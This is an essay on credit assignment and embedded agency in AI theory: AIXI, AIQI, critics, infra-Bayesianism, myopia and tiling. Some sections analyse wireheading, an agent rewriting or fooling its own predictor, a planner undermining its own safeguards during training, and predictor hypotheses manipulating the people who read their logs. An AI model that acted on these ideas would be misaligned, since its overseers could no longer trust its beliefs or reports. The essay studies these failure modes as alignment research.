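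An agent can predict well and still act badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts an example from Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who gave AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some particular policy. Suppose button A gives a reward of 0.3 per step and button B would give 1, but AIXI starts out 90% sure that pressing B means zero reward forever. It then values B at no more than 0.1 per step and keeps pressing A. Its belief about B never changes, because the rival hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that happens while it presses A. AIXI can therefore predict perfectly and still get less than a third of the reward it could.

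But Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, suggests that the two-part design isn't the problem. AIQI predicts its own future reward for each action, without modelling its observations or planning ahead. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but acts at random a fixed fraction of the time. This decision rule, like AIXI's, is fixed and doesn't learn. Yet Kim and Lee prove that, under their conditions, AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best it could still get. (The impossibility result of Lattimore and Hutter, as Kim and Lee cite it, applies to agents that never randomize.) In the example with the buttons, AIXI lacks exploration, which a fixed rule can supply. Occasional random presses would soon reveal B's reward.

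AIQI is also the closest thing so far to the "AIXI of model-free learning" that Demski said he still wanted. It fits his view quite well, because it does without a model of the world only by predicting reward. However, the proof requires a grain of truth, the assumption Demski wanted to avoid. AIQI's hypotheses have to include the correct distribution of its future rewards, which depends on its own future behaviour. The theorem also compares AIQI only with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent that has made a mistake it can't undo can still count as optimal.

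### Deriving beliefs from choices

Demski contrasts the situation in machine learning with the complete class theorem, a result in classical decision theory. Suppose an agent has three plans, whose payoffs depend on the weather:

| Plan | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5 in either weather, which beats C. An agent that avoids dominated choices will never pick C, and it will act as though it had a probability for rain. A is best if that probability is above one half, B is best if it is below, and C is never best. The theorem generalizes this, so beliefs emerge from avoiding dominated choices. Demski says that in machine learning, the learner needs predictions to get started and then has to rely on those same predictions to justify its policy.

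The contrast is less sharp than Demski makes it. The agent in the example has no probability for rain, but it has a table of the reward for every plan in every state. A learner with a single stream of experience has to build that table itself, which is most of its problem.

In the comments, someone asked how learning theory could help with decision theory at all. Learning theory usually assumes that the learner observes its loss, whereas utility can depend on parts of the universe that the agent will never see. Demski replied that "rationality should be about the update process", meaning how an agent adjusts its position, and gave three examples:

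- Logical induction describes beliefs that are not yet coherent and sets a standard for how they should approach coherence.
- Evolutionary game theory studies how successful strategies spread, as well as the equilibrium where they might end up.
- The complete class theorem describes an agent that has run out of improvements that cost it nothing. A theory could instead describe an agent that is still making them.

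The agent above, for example, could switch from C to the coin toss before it had anything like a belief about rain. Demski said that the game theory and the improvement-taking model both have drawbacks, and that the improvement-taking model doesn't yield the decision theory he wants. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches learning theory for AI alignment, replied that an agent's beliefs must be of a kind it could learn, because otherwise it is unclear how it got them. She acknowledged that some may have to come from the prior. Neither reply explains how feedback could correct an agent about value it never observes.

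### Evolution and Shapley values

Evolution learns policies without a predictor, and Demski presents it as a counterexample. It acts directly on feedback from each genome's reproductive success. He gives two reasons why this doesn't help. Artificial evolution needs someone to decide which candidates survive, so the guidance still has to come from elsewhere. And an animal can't learn this way within its lifetime, because the method requires it to die. The first reason is weak, since reinforcement learning also takes a reward function as given. The second is stronger, because an animal can't test many alternatives at once as evolution does.

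Another commenter suggested dividing credit by Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting the proceeds of a joint venture. Suppose Ann would earn 60 alone, Bob would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 120. If Ann starts and Bob joins, each adds 60. If Bob starts and Ann joins, he adds 20 and she adds 100. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is 80 for Ann and 40 for Bob.

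Demski replied that this calculation needs a model. The figures of 60 and 20 are for ventures that never took place, and an online learner can't rerun the past without Bob to find out what Ann would have earned. Another commenter proposed slightly adjusting each contributor's influence instead of removing the contributor, then joked that this is just gradient descent again.

Recent work fits Demski's reply. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values in reinforcement learning to separate an agent's skill from its luck. The method relies on causal inference, a way of working out what would have happened otherwise.

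### Predictive processing

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what this means for AI safety, found the distinction between prediction and action implausible. He had been reading *Surfing Uncertainty*, Andy Clark's book on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain uses the same machinery to predict and to act. This sounded to him like one update process instead of two. According to *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*, perception changes the model to fit the data, while action changes the data to fit the model. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles make the prediction come true.

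Demski agreed that the theory at least tries to bridge the gap, but suspected that the split would reappear elsewhere. Perceiving and planning may both be forms of inference, but both need a good model, and a separate learning process must provide it. He also noted that predictive processing turns action into prediction, while he was mostly interested in the reverse, a system that does everything by learning from reward. He tentatively thought that the theory obscures the problem more than it solves it.

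Byrnes then wrote a post with his own version of the theory, in which the neocortex runs many models at once, each predicting both what is happening and what the person will do. A model gains influence by predicting sensations and rewards correctly, fitting with models that are already influential, and predicting a large reward. The preference for reward works well for choosing actions. A hungry person favours the model in which they are about to get a snack, and so they get one. But the same preference should also make a hungry person expect to find food in any unmarked box. Byrnes first proposed that evidence normally overrides the preference, except in predictions about one's own actions, which can be self-fulfilling. In later notes on the post, he concluded that the preference for reward uses a very different mechanism, in different parts of the brain. This position is much closer to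 a two-level system than the one he took in his original objection.

### Beliefs that depend on utility

Kosoy's objection concerned the separation between the two levels. She had been working on "fuzzy" beliefs, which give each environment $\mu$ a degree of membership $\phi(\mu)$ between 0 and 1 instead of a probability. For utilities between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi(\phi) = \inf_\mu \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U] + 1 - \phi(\mu)\big)$$

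An environment with full membership is scored at its expected utility. Lower membership adds a bonus to the score, which makes the environment less likely to be the worst case. The agent picks the policy whose worst-case score is highest. Kosoy said that for such an agent the update rule depends on the utility function, and in some sense even on the policy. When Demski asked how that worked, Kosoy said she had been somewhat confused about the right rule, and then gave one.

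A simplified example shows how utility enters. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and after heads the agent must choose X or Y. Two environments both have full membership:

| Environment | Tails pays | X after heads pays | Y after heads pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Heads is equally likely in both environments, so a Bayesian who sees heads learns nothing about which one is real and can forget the utilities for tails. The worst-case agent has to remember them, because they affect whether X or Y is better. Over the whole problem, X averages 0.5 in both environments, while Y averages only 0.25 in environment 1, so X is better. If tails gave 0.5 in both environments instead, X would average 0.25 in environment 2 and Y would average 0.5 in both, so Y would be better. The agent's updated beliefs after seeing heads therefore include how much utility each environment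 would have given it on tails.

This approach grew into infra-Bayesianism. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said it is meant for analysing reinforcement learning when the real environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first proof-of-concept agent. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment whose uncertainty didn't come with probabilities. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. But the implementation handles only problems without states, where an action can't have delayed consequences by changing the world, so it doesn't yet test the part of credit assignment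 that critics help with.

Infra-Bayesianism refutes the idea that beliefs must be independent of goals, but the agent still needs beliefs, because it uses what it has learned about possible environments to work out what to do. The revised essay lists "InfraBayes" next to logical induction as a way to model the world with weaker assumptions.

### Impossibility, cost or inelegance

Learning to act without predicting is possible despite the gradient gap. Evolution does it, and so does REINFORCE, which Demski conceded was a plausible counterexample. His claim that the direction *has* to come from a predictor is therefore too strong if read literally.

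The claim holds up well if it is about how much data a learner needs. Bandit theory, the study of repeated choices where the learner sees only the reward of its own choice, measures part of this need. Suppose there are $K$ actions, each reward arrives immediately, and the rewards may follow any pattern fixed in advance. To get within a given distance of the average reward of the best single action, the learner needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $K$. If it could see the reward every action would have given, the number would grow only with the logarithm of $K$. So not seeing the other rewards adds fairly few rounds when there are ten actions, but a very large number when there are millions. Delayed rewards increase the data needed, because the learner also has to find out which action to credit. Demski also argued in terms of data in a 2021 discussion about whether the brain uses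 gradient descent, calling policy gradient "highly data inefficient".

Whether developers need a critic also depends on how hard it is to get comparisons without one. DeepSeek-R1 didn't need a critic because it could answer the same question many times and compare the results. A learner that can't go back and try again has to get its comparisons elsewhere, and a prediction is usually the easiest source.

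Inelegance alone is a weaker complaint, since a critic can be as simple as one extra number per state, and its error signal trains both parts. Having two learning procedures is a more serious defect if they interfere with each other. In Demski's example, a learner should spend its limited computing power on predicting what matters to its goals, but letting the goals influence the predictor at all risks corrupting it.

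## What a protected predictor means for an embedded agent

The most direct way to replace two learning procedures with one would be to let reward train everything, including the parts that predict. Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, illustrates the problem with this by imagining a man called Ned with a redesigned brain. Whenever something very bad happens to Ned, a learning rule adjusts his whole brain to make similar events less likely. One morning on a camping trip, a scuttling noise wakes Ned, and he opens his eyes to find a huge spider charging at him. Afterwards he finds camping less appealing, as the designer wanted. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

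All of these changes reduce the number of frights. Suppose a fright has a reward of $-100$ for Ned, and his visual system gives probability $p$ that the shape is a spider, so that he feels $-100p$. Training the visual system for reward lowers $p$ whether or not there is a spider, whereas training it for accuracy raises $p$ when there is one. The critic of the robot looking for its charger would go wrong in the same way if it learned to make its estimates high, and no number of visits to the wrong room would correct them.

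Demski concludes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that we seem doomed to use an "incorruptible" predictor, which learns from accuracy alone and supplies the gradients for the part that acts. Byrnes thinks brains have a similar arrangement. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, while the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signal, seem not to learn at all.

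### The cost of protection

An agent with limited computing power has to choose what to predict. A farmer needs to forecast frost but not the exact shape of tomorrow's clouds, and frost is more important only because of the farmer's goals. Learning from accuracy alone would not make a predictor favour frost. But if the farmer's goals could influence the predictor to focus on frost, they might also influence it to make pleasant forecasts, even if they are inaccurate. Demski compares this danger to the parasites in Holland's bucket brigade.

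It isn't enough to let goals choose the questions and accuracy alone settle the answers. When Ned closes his eyes, his visual system is as accurate as before, but it no longer receives the evidence. Byrnes describes a partial remedy in the brain, where some higher-level sensory areas seem to get a separate reward for noticing anything important, even something bad like a spider. In the comments on Demski's essay, Byrnes said the aim should be to allow as much useful influence on beliefs as possible while making outright corruption difficult. Demski basically agreed, though this falls short of an incorruptible predictor.

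The problems with protecting a predictor are worse for embedded agents. Demski connects credit assignment to learning without resets, and he avoids assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the real world. He doesn't spell out the other connections in the essay, but one can reconstruct them from Demski and Garrabrant. An agent as powerful as AIXI could predict both frost and clouds, but an agent much smaller than its world has to leave things out, so it can't avoid the drawback of protecting its predictor. AIXI's rule for updating its beliefs is also outside the world, so no action can change it, whereas an embedded agent's predictor is a physical part of the world. The agent might alter the predictor, and the predictor might work against the rest of the agent. If the predictor becomes corrupted, the agent can't go back to an earlier state, and it has to detect the problem using the same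 faulty predictor.

### Would the agent keep its protection?

An agent tiles if it would choose to keep its own design or pass it on to a successor. Demski suspects that a two-level agent does not tile. Such an agent tries to maximize utility when it looks at the world and accuracy when it looks at its beliefs, which he describes as "two different consequentialist agents". If the acting part could redesign the whole, it might remove the barrier around the predictor, and with it the structure that made it an agent.

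Suppose the robot could rewrite its critic to value every room at 1,000. Whether it would do so depends on what it maximizes. If it does whatever raises the critic's output, it will make the change, a failure known as wireheading. If its goal is a charged battery and it judges the change with its current, accurate critic, it will predict that it would wander until the battery ran out, so it will not make the change.

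Byrnes offers himself as a counterexample to Demski's worry. He wants his beliefs to be accurate, and thinks of the system that produces them as a pocket calculator, a tool that doesn't need to share his goals. In *Reward Is Not Enough* he adds that he would enjoy having a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without needing it to care about world peace. If he had full access to his own brain, he wouldn't optimize his senses for the reward that guides his decisions, because he doesn't want to end up like Ned.

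This is a good answer to the claim that a two-level agent must be unstable, but Byrnes accepts that some are unstable. If AlphaZero were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeking agent, he would want it to share his goals. His own brain has conflicts too. He may know that a narrow footbridge is safe but turn back because his brainstem reacts as if it were dangerous. With AI systems, he worries about the middle of training, which he calls the "Fraught Valley", when the part that plans may be able to undermine the other parts and have no reason not to. Earlier it is too weak to do so, and later it may understand and endorse the way it is built.

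Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve its accuracy, without searching for ways to maximize it. Demski agreed and said he had over-dramatized the issue. He now pictured an agent on top of machinery that isn't an agent and never plans ahead. The agent still can't have free access to this machinery, because it could corrupt its own learning. But Demski thinks that highly capable agents need some control over how they reason, much as people choose between methods for solving an integral. The remaining tiling worry is how to give an agent this control without letting it bias its beliefs in its own favour.

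Demski told Byrnes that it would help if the predictor knew what the acting part was planning. A logical inductor, for example, would know about a plan to fool it and could compensate. Suppose the acting part passes on only reports of sunny days. A predictor that doesn't know this will conclude that it is nearly always sunny. One that does know will avoid this mistake, but it will learn nothing about the weather from the reports, because it would get them in any climate. Demski's claim also assumes that the hardware and input channels remain intact, which is a lot to assume for an embedded agent, because they are part of the world it acts on.

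### Myopia and full agency

Byrnes's comparison with a calculator holds only if the predictor is myopic. A predictor that planned ahead might give a bad forecast today to make the world easier to predict tomorrow. In "Partial Agency", Demski explains why ordinary training tends not to encourage this. Suppose a neural network could make question 2 easy by answering question 1 badly. Training would weaken whatever produced the bad answer to question 1 and strengthen whatever produced the good answer to question 2. Parts of the network that only helped answer question 2 would be strengthened without being weakened, so the network would tend to stop giving the bad answer.

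*The Credit Assignment Problem* extends the idea from predictors to agents:

1. Learning to act always requires a model, either learned or built in.
2. Having a model always leads to some form of myopia.
3. Therefore, no learning scheme rewards full agency, which means optimizing through every channel of influence.

The conclusion is a conjecture from Demski's October 2019 post "Defining Myopia". He describes an agent by how much weight each reward gets in each of its decisions. The agent is myopic if those weights aren't consistent across its decisions. It may then refuse changes that would be improvements under the weights of every decision.

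For example, suppose an agent values today's reward in full and all later rewards at half. On each of three days, it can give up 2 to gain 3 the next day. It always refuses, because 3 at half value is only 1.5. Accepting all three offers would have these effects:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −2 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Value of the whole plan to that day's decision | +0.5 | +3 | +2.5 | – |

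Every day that it has a choice, the agent would prefer a plan of always accepting to one of always refusing, yet it never accepts.

Demski conjectured that no learning system can eventually learn to take all such improvements. He reasoned by analogy with mechanism design, the study of how to set up incentives, which is known for its negative results. But he called the conjecture vague, because he hadn't defined "learning to take all the improvements". He also argued that it might be false, because agents often benefit from becoming more consistent. The agent above, for example, would gain if it could bind itself on day 1 to accept every offer. If many agents would change themselves in this direction, it may not be so hard to design training that leads to full agency.

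One commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms would solve the credit assignment problem, given enough time. Demski replied that these algorithms need a fixed function for scoring candidates, which an online learner doesn't have. The commenter later withdrew a narrower version of the argument, after Demski pointed out that a candidate that makes the next round easier also helps its competitors.

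REINFORCE is a plausible counterexample to the argument's first premise. Evolution also learns without a predictor, though Demski thinks it is myopic anyway. His main example for the second premise is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has already done, and taking both boxes then looks better in either case. The predictor expects this and leaves the main box empty. The agent would have done better by committing to one box before working anything out. Decision theories based on logical induction fail this test, and Demski says that for any particular patch, someone can find a problem that defeats it. This evidence falls short of showing that every model leads to myopia.

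The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises if only the predictor is myopic. A weather service that tries only to get tomorrow's forecast right can still be useful to a farmer who plans decades ahead. Demski calls the argument "pretty out there" and doesn't claim to believe it with high probability.

### When predictions change the world

A predictor can still behave badly when reward is kept away from it. In "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction", from February 2020, Demski considers a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are pieces of code. They make forecasts, but they can also write to diagnostic logs, which people read and may act on. Bayes' rule shifts weight to the hypotheses that predict better than the others, so a hypothesis gains a lot by causing events that only it predicted, and nothing by making the world easier for all of them to predict. Demski compares a hypothesis that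 causes such events to a gene that makes the air toxic for everyone, but slightly less so for its carriers.

Suppose there are ten hypotheses, each with a weight of 10%. One writes a stock tip that causes an unusual event. That hypothesis had given the event a probability of 90%, and the other nine had given it 1%. The predictor's overall probability was $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.099$. After the event, the manipulative hypothesis has a weight of $0.09/0.099$, or about 91%. The predictor has lost $-\log_2 0.099 \approx 3.3$ bits, while a forecast of 50% would have lost only 1 bit. If the hypothesis had instead caused an event to which all ten gave 99%, the predictor would have lost only about 0.01 bits, but the hypothesis's weight would have stayed at 10%.

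The damage here is limited because the predictor now mostly follows the manipulator. If the same thing happens again, the predictor will give the event a probability of about 82%. A Bayesian mixture of ten equally weighted hypotheses never loses more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits in total beyond what its best hypothesis loses. But the best hypothesis may also predict badly. Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal weight and take turns causing events, each of which has a probability of 90% under the hypothesis that causes it and 1% under the other. Over two rounds, each hypothesis gives the events a joint probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. The predictor loses 6.8 bits, the weights are equal again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

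A third hypothesis, C, that predicted both tricks would end the contest. If all three started with equal weight, C would have 98% of the weight after two rounds. An agent too small to represent its world may not have such a hypothesis. But the contest between A and B can continue only if a hypothesis with about 1% of the weight can still affect events. Demski assumes that people give more attention to the logs of more probable hypotheses, which would make it harder for such a low-weight hypothesis to have an effect.

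One commenter objected that in probability theory a hypothesis is a static event, so it can't want or do anything. Demski replied that in a working system a hypothesis may be code that runs, and that "want" was shorthand for the tendency of some strategies to gain weight. Another commenter blamed the logs, which they called an implementation flaw, but the same problem can arise without logs if people use the predictions to make decisions that affect events. A third objected that a hypothesis usually beats its rivals because it contains true information that they lack. That is a problem only when the hypothesis itself caused the information to be true.

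Demski was less sure that the argument applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a single network and doesn't reweight a set of competing ones, although a large network may behave somewhat like a collection of smaller competing networks. He also accepted that the argument doesn't apply to training data that the network can't influence.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations and rewards, but treats its own actions as coming from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and observations as a single sequence. Its hypotheses therefore gain or lose weight partly according to how well they predict the agent's actions.

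This can favour a worse model of the environment. Suppose the environment copies each action back as an observation. One hypothesis includes this rule but gives each action a probability of 50%. Another gives 90% to each action the agent takes, but only 60% to each observation. Each step multiplies the first hypothesis's weight by $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the second's by $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. If they start with equal weights, the second's weight is about 2,200 times as large after 100 steps. AIXI scores only the observations, so it would soon reject the second hypothesis.

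Joint AIXI has so many hypotheses that if any program can predict the actions, some hypothesis gets both the actions and the copying rule right. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider action sequences that no program can compute, and prove that joint AIXI never reliably learns the copying rule for some of them. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one solves this for deterministic environments, but probably not for random ones. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself.

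*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that consider hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves and any other agents. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, an agent's predictions converge to the truth, even while other agents are learning. Including the true universe is difficult because it contains agents that use the same kind of predictor to predict each other. The paper proves that there is a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use it.

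Such an agent has the equivalent of hypothesis C, and its predictor takes its own future actions into account. But it still has two levels. Bayesian updating trains the predictor for accuracy, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. Reward enters the predictor only as something to predict, so the mathematics protects the predictor without any work by the agent. The paper leaves open how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals, which is close to Demski's tiling problem. Its agents are also incomputable, so they never have to choose between predicting frost and predicting clouds. Any practical version would probably lose the guarantee that the true universe is among its hypotheses.

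Self-prediction can also make false beliefs harder to correct. AIXI with a dogmatic prior avoids button B because it believes that pressing B causes zero reward. An embedded agent may also avoid B because it would treat its own choice to press B as evidence that it lives in a universe without rewards. Random exploration could correct this belief too, but it could also permanently disable the agent.
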